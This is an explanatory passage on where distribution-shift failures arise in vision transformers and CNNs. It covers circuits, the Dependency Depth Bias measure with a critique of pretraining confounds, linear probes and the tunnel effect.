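# Shallow and deep layers under distribution shift: which parts of a network carry generalisation and which parts fail

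## Layers, circuits and distribution shift

A deep neural network is a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before it and passes on the result. Layers near the input are called "shallow" and layers near the output "deep", but the dividing line varies from study to study.

Image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, often lose accuracy on pictures from a different source than their training pictures. Researchers want to know where in the network that loss arises, and in particular whether shallow and deep layers contribute to it differently. The answer could help engineers choose among trained models without labelled data from the new source, and decide which layers to retrain.

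### How an image passes through a vision transformer

Many of the recent measurements concern the vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts a picture into square patches; a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence.

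The sequence then goes through 12 layers, each with an attention module and a feedforward module (often called an MLP in papers). The attention module has 12 heads that work in parallel. For every patch, each head computes a weighted mix of information from all the patches, so evidence of an ear in one place can combine with evidence of a trunk in another. The feedforward module then transforms each patch's vector separately. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the classification token's vector into one score per class.

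In symbols, if $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell,$$

where LN is a rescaling step. The plus signs matter most for what follows. A module does not replace the vectors that reach it; it adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They were writing about language models, but the ViT has the same additive design. Because of it, a head in layer 9 can use something that a head in layer 2 added, with no help from the layers between. And whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it.

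That makes it possible to draw the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feedforward modules and the output. Each edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one. A ViT-Base has more than 11,000 edges if each head counts as a single receiver. A circuit is the part of this graph that produces a given behaviour, such as recognising zebras. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subset of the edges, and counts it as faithful if the network performs nearly as well when only those edges carry their normal signal. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each edge a weight that reflects its effect on the output, to measure how much of a model's total dependence lies at each depth.

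In convolutional networks, the older design for images, an early unit covers only a small window of the picture. A whole dog doesn't fit in that window, so early layers detect edges, colours and textures, and only later layers can detect whole objects. A ViT's architecture doesn't impose this order, because attention spans the full picture from the first layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, checked whether the order appears anyway. They studied four ViTs that differed only in their pretraining, the first round of training on a large general dataset. For each of 768 neurons per layer, they found which of 20,000 common English words best fitted the pictures that the neuron responded to most strongly, and they dropped weak matches. Colours dominated the first layer, where 19 neurons of one model matched "green". They had almost vanished by the last layer,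 where objects, animals and plants dominated.

A word list misses anything that has no common word. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues had people label about 6,600 features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activity into many rarely active parts. The labels showed the same progression in finer detail. One very early feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only if they line up with the patch grid. Another, about halfway through the network, responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

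This division between layers is only a tendency, and colour information from the first layer can still be present in the residual stream at the twelfth. Labels of this kind also describe what a neuron responds to, not whether the model's answer depends on it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and the difference between the two is the distribution shift. For example, a classifier might be trained on photographs and tested on sketches. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a dataset for such tests. It has 9,991 images in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), each with the same seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Photographs are the least abstract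 of the four styles and sketches the most. A line drawing of a giraffe shows the neck and legs but usually leaves out the coat colour, the skin texture and the savannah behind it.

Accuracy drops sharply on styles absent from training. According to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images, and then trained on a single PACS style averaged 96.6% accuracy on that style and 67.7% on the others. ViTs without pretraining averaged 47.7% and 20.1%, where random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. Training on photographs seems to generalise especially poorly to the other styles. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, averaged 42.2% after ordinary training on photographs alone, compared with 76.5% after training on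 cartoons.

Distribution shift includes image corruption as well as style changes that keep the same classes. Noise, blur, fog or compression alters the pixels, but a blurred picture of a guitar still shows a guitar. The standard test set CIFAR-10-C applies 19 such corruptions at five strengths, and *TASTE* (2026) describes them as changes to low-level image statistics that largely preserve the content.

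Subgroup proportions can also change while every individual picture stays ordinary. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, put this case and the arrival of new domains into one formula. They treat the training data as a mixture of domains $d$, each with its own distribution $P_d$ and a weight $q_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d.$$

Under distribution shift, the test data mix domains in different proportions from the training data. If none of the test domains appeared in training, the model faces new domains, such as sketches after training on photographs, or slides from a hospital that was not in the training set. If the training data included all the test domains, only the proportions change. Average accuracy can then hide a failure on one subgroup, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In one WILDS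 task, classifying land use from satellite images, a model scores 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa.

Shifts in proportions cause errors when a model relies on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. In the dataset Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a model can score well by classifying the background. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label only in the training data, while the bird's shape is a core feature, which also predicts the label elsewhere. Whether a feature counts as core or spurious depends on which other data the model is used on. For example, a giraffe's coat pattern is a good feature for photographs from any zoo but useless for a line drawing.

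Finally, the test data may contain new classes. If the PACS classifier is shown a bicycle, none of its seven answers is right, so the sensible goal is to detect that the picture belongs to none of its classes. Research on this problem has its own vocabulary, which causes some confusion. *COOkeD* (2025), for example, reserves "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for new classes and counts a familiar class in a new style as in-distribution, because the classifier should get it right. Studies of OOD accuracy need a wider meaning that includes new styles, since accuracy is only defined where a right answer exists.

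Results from one kind of distribution shift may not generalise to another, so a finding about layers under blur may not apply under a change of style. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models withstood image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### What it means for a layer to contribute

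The claim that a layer "contributes" to a result can mean at least three things, and distinguishing them makes much of the apparent disagreement in the literature easier to follow.

It can mean that the output depends on the layer. Ablation tests this by replacing the signal of a component or an edge with an uninformative value, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and recording how much the output changes. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "giraffe". If the score drops to 0.2 when the last feedforward module outputs its average over the whole dataset instead of its real response, the score depended on that module. Researchers can choose different uninformative values. *Inside-Out* uses the dataset average, while Żukowska and colleagues use the signal from a copy of the picture in which software has replaced the object with plausible background.

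Saying that a layer carries generalisation can also mean that the answer can be read from that layer. A linear probe tests this by freezing the network, collecting one layer's activations for a set of labelled images, and training a simple linear classifier on them. If a probe on layer 8 labels 80% of sketches correctly while the full network manages 55%, then layer 8 held usable information about sketches that the network's final answer did not reflect. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the probe was trained on labelled sketches and the network's own classifier was not. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) stresses that probes can only look for attributes that someone has already labelled. The network may also never use the information that a probe can extract.

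Finally, it can mean that training the layer on flawed data caused the failure. An experimenter can test this by retraining one group of layers on flawed or corrected data, with the others frozen, and checking whether the failure appears or goes away. For example, if a model classifies waterbirds by the water, the experimenter could retrain only its first four layers on pictures with shuffled backgrounds, then only its last four, and compare the worst-group accuracies. A successful repair does not show where the fault began, since a late layer can learn to ignore a bad signal from an early one. Starting with a sound network and exposing one group of layers to the flawed data gives more direct evidence of the cause.

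What information a layer contains, how much the output depends on that layer, and whether it caused the network to rely on a particular feature are separate questions. For example, the outline of a giraffe might be easy to read from layer 8 while ablating that layer barely changes the output, because the final layers rely on the coat pattern. They might rely on it because of what the first layers learned in training.

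### R² and rank correlation

Most of the evidence that connects depth to generalisation is correlational. Researchers gather a pool of trained models, compute some internal quantity for each, and check whether it goes along with OOD accuracy. They usually report one or both of two statistics. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line through the points accounts for, from 0 to 1. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) ignores the values and compares only the order. With $n$ models, no ties, and $D$ for the difference between a model's two ranks,

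$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

The two statistics can disagree badly. Here are five invented models and two invented measures, P and Q:

| Model | OOD accuracy | P | Q |
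|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 | 4 |
| B | 31% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 32% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 33% | 4 | 1 |
| E | 70% | 5 | 20 |
| R² with OOD accuracy | | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Rank correlation with OOD accuracy | | 1.0 | 0.0 |

P ranks the models perfectly by accuracy but does not rise in proportion to it. Q ranks the first four models in exactly the reverse order, yet its R² is very high because one outlying model almost entirely determines the fitted line.

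Real pools show the same thing in milder form. For ViTs trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the supplement to *Inside-Out* reports one predictor with an R² of 0.08 and a rank correlation of 0.76. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared some two dozen predictors on PACS, with a pool of 48 models for their own measure. A predictor based on the models' confidence had a higher R² than plain accuracy on held-out training-domain data (0.64 against 0.59) but a lower rank correlation (0.58 against 0.73). Rank correlation matters more for picking the best model from a pool, and Banerjee and colleagues use it as their primary measure.

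The correlation also depends on which models are in the pool. On PACS, the ViTs in *Inside-Out* include unpretrained ones that average about 20% OOD accuracy and pretrained ones that average close to 70%. Any quantity that separates those two groups will correlate with OOD accuracy, much as Q does because of model E. Even a correlation within each group would not show that changing the quantity in a given model would change its accuracy.

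Do the contributions of shallow and deep layers relate differently to OOD accuracy, and in which sense of "contribution"? Peng and colleagues study dependence. They predict which models will generalise using their Dependency Depth Bias, the logarithm of the ratio of a circuit's deep dependencies to its shallow ones. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) uses linear probes and finds that intermediate layers hold up better than the final ones under shift.

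## Models that depend on deep layers generalise better

Two vision transformers (ViTs) can score equally well on photographs and very differently on sketches. Someone choosing between them rarely has labelled sketches to test them on, and so needs another measure that correlates with OOD accuracy. The usual candidates are accuracy on held-out ID data and average confidence on unlabelled pictures from the new source. Both measure only the network's outputs. *Inside-Out* (Yunxiang Peng, Mengmeng Ma, Ziyu Yao and Xi Peng, CVPR, June 2026) instead examines which connections inside the network the output depends on. In large collections of trained ViTs, models that depended mostly on deep layers tended to do better on new domains than models that relied on shallow layers.

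Their explanation is that deep layers encode abstract content that survives a change of domain, while shallow layers pick up correlations that hold only in the training domain. This fits what layers at each depth tend to detect. For example, a line drawing of a giraffe keeps the animal's overall shape, which later layers tend to detect, but lacks the coat texture that an early layer can pass straight to the classifier. However, the experiments test only whether dependence on deep layers correlates with OOD performance, and they don't identify what information the deep connections carry.

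### From single edges to a map of layers

The method begins with a weight for every edge in the network. As *Inside-Out* defines it, the weight of an edge $e$ is the change in the network's output that results from ablating that edge alone, with the dataset average in its place:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\setminus e}(x),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact network's list of class probabilities for picture $x$, $M_{\setminus e}(x)$ is the list after the ablation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pictures in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities $p$ lies from another list $q$:

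$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It equals zero if the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "giraffe" and 0.1 for "horse". If ablating an edge changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the edge gets a weight of 0.31 for that photograph. If they change only to 0.88 and 0.12, the weight is 0.002.

This calculation uses no labels, so it works on unlabelled images. For the same reason, it gives as much weight to an edge that pushes the network towards a wrong answer as to one that pushes it towards the right answer.

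Ablating each edge in turn would take far too long. According to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, one pass of 32 pictures through a ViT-Base takes about 123 milliseconds on the graphics card that the team used, so 11,000 separate ablations would take more than 20 minutes for those 32 pictures alone. Peng and colleagues instead estimate all the weights together with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a technique from research on language models. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with calculus. A backward pass, the same computation that adjusts a network during training, gives the rate at which the KL divergence would change if the input to a component changed slightly. Multiplying that rate by the size of the change that an ablation would make gives an estimate of the ablation's effect:

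$$\hat{c}(e) \approx (\bar{a}_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial h_v}\right|_{s}.$$

Here $a_u$ is the signal from the sending component $u$, $\bar{a}_u$ is its average, $h_v$ is the input to the receiving component $v$, and $s$ indexes the $m$ points at which the backward pass computes the rate.

The KL divergence is zero at the intact network, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope there is also zero. Measuring the slope only at that point would make every edge appear to have no effect. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the real input and an uninformative one. Peng and colleagues used five steps, and the full calculation took about 1.6 seconds per 32 pictures, roughly 13 times as long as running the model. They did not use a somewhat more faithful method because it required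 much more computation.

Each model has thousands of edge weights, which makes models hard to compare, so the next step is to sum the weights by layer. Entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ of the resulting matrix is the total weight of all edges from components in layer $i$ to components in layer $j$, and a separate column gives the totals for edges into the output. A 12-layer network has 78 such sums, counting only connections from a layer to a later layer or to the output.

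Which of these sums go along with good generalisation? Peng and colleagues computed the matrix for every model in a collection, measured each model's performance on a new domain, and applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for the weighted sum of matrix entries that correlates most strongly with an outcome. For a task $T$, with $\Lambda^{(k)}$ for the matrix of model $k$ written out as a list and $y_T^{(k)}$ for its OOD performance,

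$$v_T = \arg\max_v \; \mathrm{corr}_k\big(v \cdot \Lambda^{(k)},\; y_T^{(k)}\big).$$

With one outcome per model, this amounts to a multiple regression. Peng and colleagues call the result, $v_T$, a generalisation motif, and it has one number for each pair of layers. The motifs vary from task to task, but dependence on deep connections is repeatedly associated with good OOD performance, and dependence on shallow connections with poor OOD performance.

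A motif by itself is weak evidence. One of the collections contains only 72 models, and CCA has 78 free parameters, so it could fit almost any outcome perfectly unless something constrains it. However, the motifs suggested a much simpler quantity with almost nothing to fit.

### The Dependency Depth Bias

That quantity is the Dependency Depth Bias (DDB), which *Inside-Out* defines as

$$\mathrm{DDB} = \log \frac{\sum_{\text{deep}} \Lambda_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{shallow}} \Lambda_{ij}}.$$

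The value is zero when the output depends equally on deep and shallow connections, positive when it depends more on deep ones, and negative when it depends more on shallow ones.

A threshold τ, greater than 0 and at most 0.5, sets which layers count as shallow and which as deep. Presumably, the first fraction τ of the layers is shallow and the last fraction τ is deep, which leaves out the layers in between unless τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.3, the value that worked best for two of the three variants, each group in a 12-layer network has three or four layers.

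The variants count different connections. DDB_global counts those throughout the network, DDB_deep focuses on those from deep layers to other deep layers, and DDB_out counts only direct connections from a layer to the output.

An invented network with five layers shows the arithmetic. With τ = 0.4, layers 1 and 2 are shallow, layers 4 and 5 are deep, and layer 3 is neither. Each row of the table is a sending layer and each column a receiver:

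| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 | | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 3 | | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 4 | | | | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Layer 5 | | | | | 2.5 |

DDB_out uses only the last column. The deep layers send 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.0 to the output and the shallow layers send 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so DDB_out is ln(4.0/0.5) = 2.08. If the shallow layers sent 4.0 and the deep layers 0.5, DDB_out would be −2.08.

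One way to compute DDB_deep in the example is to divide the one connection between deep layers (1.0) by the one between shallow layers (0.5) and take the logarithm, which gives ln(1.0/0.5) = 0.69. For DDB_global, we can count each connection under the layer that sends it. The deep layers then send 5.0 in total and the shallow layers 2.0, which gives ln(5.0/2.0) = 0.92. These are the simplest groupings that fit the descriptions of the two variants.

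DDB is a logarithm, so a modest difference in its value means a large difference in the underlying ratio. If the logarithm is natural, a DDB_out of 3 means the output depends about 20 times as much on its direct connections from deep layers as on those from shallow layers.

### The models and the tasks

Peng and colleagues needed ViTs that varied widely in how well they generalise, so they trained their own from six starting points, listed in the supplement. One was a network with random weights. Another was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which had learned to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled pictures. Two were versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI trained one, and the other was trained on the public LAION-2B collection. The last two had learned to classify labelled pictures, one from ImageNet-21k and the other from ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k,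 a smaller set with 1,000 classes.

From each starting point, they trained networks on one domain with three learning rates (0.03, 0.01 and 0.003), two batch sizes (128 and 256) and two strengths of weight decay (0 and 0.01), which keeps a network's weights small. They trained either the whole network or only the final classifier. These combinations give 144 networks for each training domain, or 72 for one dataset where they trained only without weight decay. They had first run a wider search to make sure that every starting point had at least one setting near its best.

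The tasks come from three datasets. PACS contains images in four styles, and training on each style and testing on each of the other three gives 12 tasks. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations, which gives another 12. The kinds of animals stay the same across locations, but the vegetation, light and camera angle change. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides in which the model has to detect tumours, and testing on two hospitals that were absent from training gives the last two tasks. The supplement's plots show these 26 tasks, although its text gives the number as 34. The tasks are less independent than their number suggests, because all 26 use just nine sets of trained networks. For example, a network trained on PACS photographs is used in three tasks.

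### How well DDB predicts OOD performance

The table shows averages of the per-task scores in the supplement. Each cell gives R², then the rank correlation with OOD performance. ATC (average thresholded confidence) is a baseline that predicts accuracy from the share of unlabelled target images on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on ID data.

| Predictor | PACS | Camelyon17 | Terra Incognita |
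|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.71 |
| ATC | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.36 |
| DDB_global | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.81 |
| DDB_deep | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.79 |
| DDB_out | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.84 |

DDB_out is the most consistent measure. It ranks the models better than ID accuracy does in 23 of the 26 tasks, and its rank correlation never falls below 0.73, while ID accuracy's drops to 0.51 on one Camelyon17 hospital. The baselines' performance depends more on the dataset. ATC, for example, ranks models nearly as well as DDB_out on Camelyon17 but is almost useless on several Terra Incognita tasks.

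On PACS, though, the advantage over ID accuracy depends on the statistic. It is clear in R² (0.86 against 0.77), but the difference in rank correlation (0.90 against 0.88) would rarely matter when picking the best model. DDB_deep has no advantage in rank correlation. The evidence is stronger on Terra Incognita, where DDB_out has a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for ID accuracy.

Results vary widely between tasks. For models trained on PACS photographs and tested on sketches, DDB_deep has an R² of 0.866, while ID accuracy has only 0.648. Average confidence predicts poorly there, with an R² of 0.22, as one would expect if models trained on photographs are confidently wrong about drawings. For models trained on art paintings and tested on photographs, ID accuracy does best, with an R² of 0.976 against 0.957 for DDB_out, so other measures can add little. DDB_deep ranks those models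 rather badly, with a correlation of 0.67.

DDB_out has its largest advantage over ID accuracy on Terra Incognita when models are trained on location 43 and tested on location 46, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.60 for ID accuracy. When the two locations are swapped, ID accuracy does better, with 0.88 against 0.82 for DDB_out.

The abstract of *Inside-Out* reports an average improvement of 13.4% over existing measures. This is the difference of 0.134 between the composite scores for DDB_out (0.766) and ID accuracy (0.632). Each score averages R² and two kinds of rank correlation over the three datasets. Another version of the abstract on the conference's website gives 11.0%. The composite also uses an R² of 0.75 for Camelyon17, but the two plots in the supplement average 0.66. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they make the third digit of the 13.4% figure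 unreliable.

The choice of τ matters more for some variants than for others. DDB_out is fairly robust, with a mean R² between 0.74 and 0.80 for every τ that *Inside-Out* reports, from 0.1 to 0.5. In the supplement, DDB_deep has a mean R² of 0.75 at τ = 0.3 but only 0.43 to 0.49 at every other value, which is below the average for ID accuracy. DDB_global works best at τ = 0.1, with an R² of 0.68, and falls to 0.52 at τ = 0.2.

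Peng and colleagues compared these values of τ by their correlation with measured OOD performance, so part of DDB_deep's success may come from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. A sharp peak at one threshold is also odd if deep dependence is simply good, because moving the boundary by a layer or so shouldn't matter that much. DDB_out supports the view better because its curve is flatter.

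### What happens during training

DDB also tracks OOD performance during training. Peng and colleagues followed a strong and a weak generaliser on each dataset, over about 200 training steps on PACS and 1,000 on the other two. *Inside-Out* reports that DDB rose from 2.6 to 4.1 in the strong generalisers and stayed near −0.9 in the weak ones. If the logarithm is natural, the strong models went from depending about 13 times as much on deep connections as on shallow ones to about 60 times as much. The weak models depended on deep connections less than half as much as on shallow ones.

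This rules out the trivial possibility that training does not change DDB, but it is otherwise modest evidence. Many quantities, including ID accuracy, rise together while a network learns, and two that rise over the same 200 steps will look closely related whether or not one affects the other. A strong model that starts with a DDB of 2.6 is already far more dependent on deep connections, and probably owes much of that dependence to pretraining.

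### Pretraining as a common cause

Pretraining could explain the whole correlation. A ViT trained on millions of varied pictures may depend more on its deep layers, and it will also recognise a cartoon dog better than a ViT trained on only a few thousand photographs. DDB and OOD accuracy would then rise together across the collection even if dependence on deep layers had no effect on generalisation.

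The starting points do differ enormously. These are the average accuracies in the supplement, in per cent, with ID accuracy before OOD accuracy:

| Starting point | PACS | Camelyon17 | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 47.7 / 20.1 | 93.4 / 68.6 | 56.5 / 22.1 |
| MAE | 58.0 / 24.2 | 91.2 / 83.6 | 63.3 / 22.0 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 92.1 / 69.5 | 95.5 / 88.1 | 77.2 / 33.4 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 91.3 / 69.3 | 96.2 / 88.7 | 75.0 / 33.8 |
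| ImageNet-21k | 96.6 / 67.7 | 97.9 / 91.7 | 80.7 / 34.4 |
| ImageNet-1k | 92.2 / 65.8 | 96.4 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 28.6 |

On PACS the models fall into two groups. Networks that began with random weights or from the MAE average 20% to 24% on new styles, and the rest average 66% to 70%. A measure could predict OOD accuracy well just by separating these groups. If all 48 networks from the two weak starting points ranked below the other 96, a measure that was 0 for the weak starting points and 1 for the others would have a rank correlation of 0.82 with OOD accuracy, despite containing no information about depth or about differences within a group. Its R² would also be about 0.82 if accuracies within each group had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. DDB_out's averages for these two statistics on PACS are 0.90 and 0.86.

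Weak starting points also do badly on familiar pictures, so the confound inflates the scores of both ID accuracy and DDB. That doesn't by itself explain why DDB_out beats ID accuracy on Terra Incognita, but differences between starting points could. ViTs from ImageNet-1k and from OpenAI's CLIP have almost the same ID accuracy there (77.1% and 77.2%), yet the CLIP ones score five points higher at new locations. ID accuracy can't tell the two apart. DDB could if CLIP's pretraining happened to leave networks more dependent on deep layers, and it would then predict better only because it separated the CLIP networks from the others. Comparing DDB with a predictor based only on which of the six starting points a network came from would settle this, but the supplement's list of baselines doesn't include one.

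The same averages raise a doubt about the shortcut explanation. A model that relies on shallow shortcuts should do well on its own domain and badly elsewhere, but on PACS and Terra Incognita the randomly initialised networks do badly on both. On PACS they lose 27.6 points between ID and OOD data, while the ImageNet-21k networks, with more than three times their OOD accuracy, lose 28.9. On Terra Incognita the ImageNet-21k networks lose more than the random ones, 46 points against 34. On average, then, the good generalisers on these two datasets have learned more, but they lose no less accuracy under shift. A low DDB may simply mean that a network has not learned much yet. Camelyon17 fits the shortcut explanation better. The random networks reach 93.4% on familiar hospitals and 68.6% on new ones, a loss of 25 points, while those from the four strong starting points lose no more than 8.

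Comparing models that share a starting point would separate these explanations. If, among ViTs that all began from ImageNet-21k, those with higher DDB also did better on sketches, differences in pretraining could not be the reason. Peng and colleagues trained the models needed for this test, but their plots pool all six starting points and the supplement gives no correlation for any one of them. Half of the networks would be of little use because only their final classifier was trained. Within one starting point, these networks share the same frozen layers, so their DDB can differ only through the classifier. That leaves 12 fully trained networks per starting point and training domain on PACS and Terra Incognita, and six on Camelyon17, which is enough for a first look if the results are combined across starting points.

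Correlations of this kind have shrunk before when the groups were separated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares 26 measures of circuits across models of different sizes. Pooling the models inflated the associations between measures, and most of the correlations within individual models were not significant. Which model a circuit came from explained the largest share of the variance in every measure but one. The measures did not include DDB and the outcome was not OOD accuracy, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that pooling dissimilar models can easily produce strong correlations between properties of their circuits.

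### A second set of tests

In September 2026 Banerjee and colleagues compared DDB with other predictors, including their own measure, which compares a model's circuits across domains. Their models were trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one, whereas the PACS models of Peng and colleagues were trained on a single style. Besides PACS, they used Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, and DomainNet, which has about 600,000 pictures in 345 classes and six domains.

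| Dataset | DDB: rank correlation | DDB: R² | ID accuracy: rank correlation | ID accuracy: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Office-Home | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| DomainNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The PACS row may not be a new measurement. Its two values for DDB match the averages in *Inside-Out*, 0.897 and 0.862, truncated to two decimals. So do the two PACS values for the Circuit Shift Score, a measure from the same paper for monitoring a single model after deployment. Four such matches would be a surprising coincidence if they came from different networks under a different training scheme. Peng and colleagues did not use Office-Home or DomainNet, so the new information is in those two rows.

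DDB still works on DomainNet, but less well, and its rank correlation there is hardly better than that of ID accuracy. The other predictors in the comparison also weaken on larger datasets, so DomainNet is probably harder for all of them. But DDB's rank correlation falls further than most, by 0.26 from PACS to DomainNet, compared with 0.11 for both ID accuracy and ATC.

The figures for DDB cover only ViTs, while those for ID accuracy come from a pool of 48 models that also includes convolutional networks and a simpler design without attention, so the two are not directly comparable. The pool combines four architectures with four training objectives and three forms of regularisation, so if the DDB figures come from its ViTs, they are based on 12 models. With so few, a rank correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.9, and one of 0.79 with a true value between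 about 0.4 and 0.94.

These results are still relevant to the pretraining confound. Banerjee and colleagues varied the training objective and the regularisation, but do not list pretraining as a factor. If their ViTs all had the same pretraining, the 0.79 on Office-Home would be the first sign that DDB can rank such models. However, the training objectives differ a good deal, and some explicitly push a network to treat all training domains alike. Such an objective might raise both DDB and OOD accuracy without one causing the other.

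Unlike plain ID accuracy, DDB also requires unlabelled images from the target domain, as Banerjee and colleagues note. This makes it practical for a hospital that has already collected its own slides, but not for a developer who doesn't yet know where a model will be used.

### Raising DDB on purpose

All of this evidence either compares models that differ in many ways at once or follows models as they train. Nobody appears to have deliberately raised a model's DDB and measured the effect on its OOD accuracy. The supplement to *Inside-Out* contains no such experiment, and the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues only ranks models that are already trained.

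One version of the experiment would train pairs of ViTs with the same initialisation, data and settings, but penalise one network in each pair for direct dependence of its output on the first few layers. If the penalised networks were as accurate on photographs and more accurate on sketches, shallow dependence would be a cause of the failure. However, DDB can probably change for reasons unrelated to generalisation. For instance, scaling up what the last feedforward module adds to the residual stream would tend to raise DDB_out without helping the network recognise sketches. A network that memorises its training pictures in its last layers could also have a high DDB, but there would be no reason to expect it to recognise a giraffe in a line drawing.

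## Deep layers discard what new domains need

A network can depend heavily on its deep layers even if those layers have lost information that would help it on new data. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's output, can reveal this loss, but DDB can't. Researchers have found that in many networks, a probe does better on unfamiliar pictures when it uses an intermediate layer instead of the last one. The usual explanation is that the final layers keep the information needed to predict the training labels and drop much of the rest.

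### The tunnel effect

Practitioners had noticed that when they reused a trained network for a new task, intermediate layers often worked better than the last one, but they didn't know why. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *The Tunnel Effect*. They trained three kinds of network on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and trained a linear probe on every layer. In VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, the probe on layer 7 reached 98% of the full network's accuracy. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, the probes reached 95% at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29.

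Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to roughly this point the extractor, and the layers after it the tunnel. The extractor makes the classes linearly separable. The tunnel hardly improves the probes' accuracy, but it compresses the activations. To measure this, the team used the numerical rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. If $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix,

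$$\text{numerical rank} = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i > 0.001\,\sigma_1 \,\}.$$

In VGG-19, the rank falls through the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. Pictures of the same class move closer together, and the centres of different classes move apart. A ten-way classifier doesn't need the differences within a class. For example, a network that only has to answer "truck" can drop whatever separates a fire engine from a cement mixer.

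To test whether the tunnel discards information that a later user might want, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes. Probe accuracy rose through the extractor and fell in the tunnel, closely following the rank. In most of the experiments, the last layer before the tunnel worked best for the new classes.

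The length of the tunnel seems to depend on how much of the network's capacity the task leaves unused. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, which began at the fourth layer every time. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel and moved the drop in OOD accuracy to a later layer. The tunnel also forms very early, as the rank of the deep layers collapsed during the first few dozen training steps. The tunnel layers still learn something useful, since resetting their weights to their initial values badly damaged the network's accuracy.

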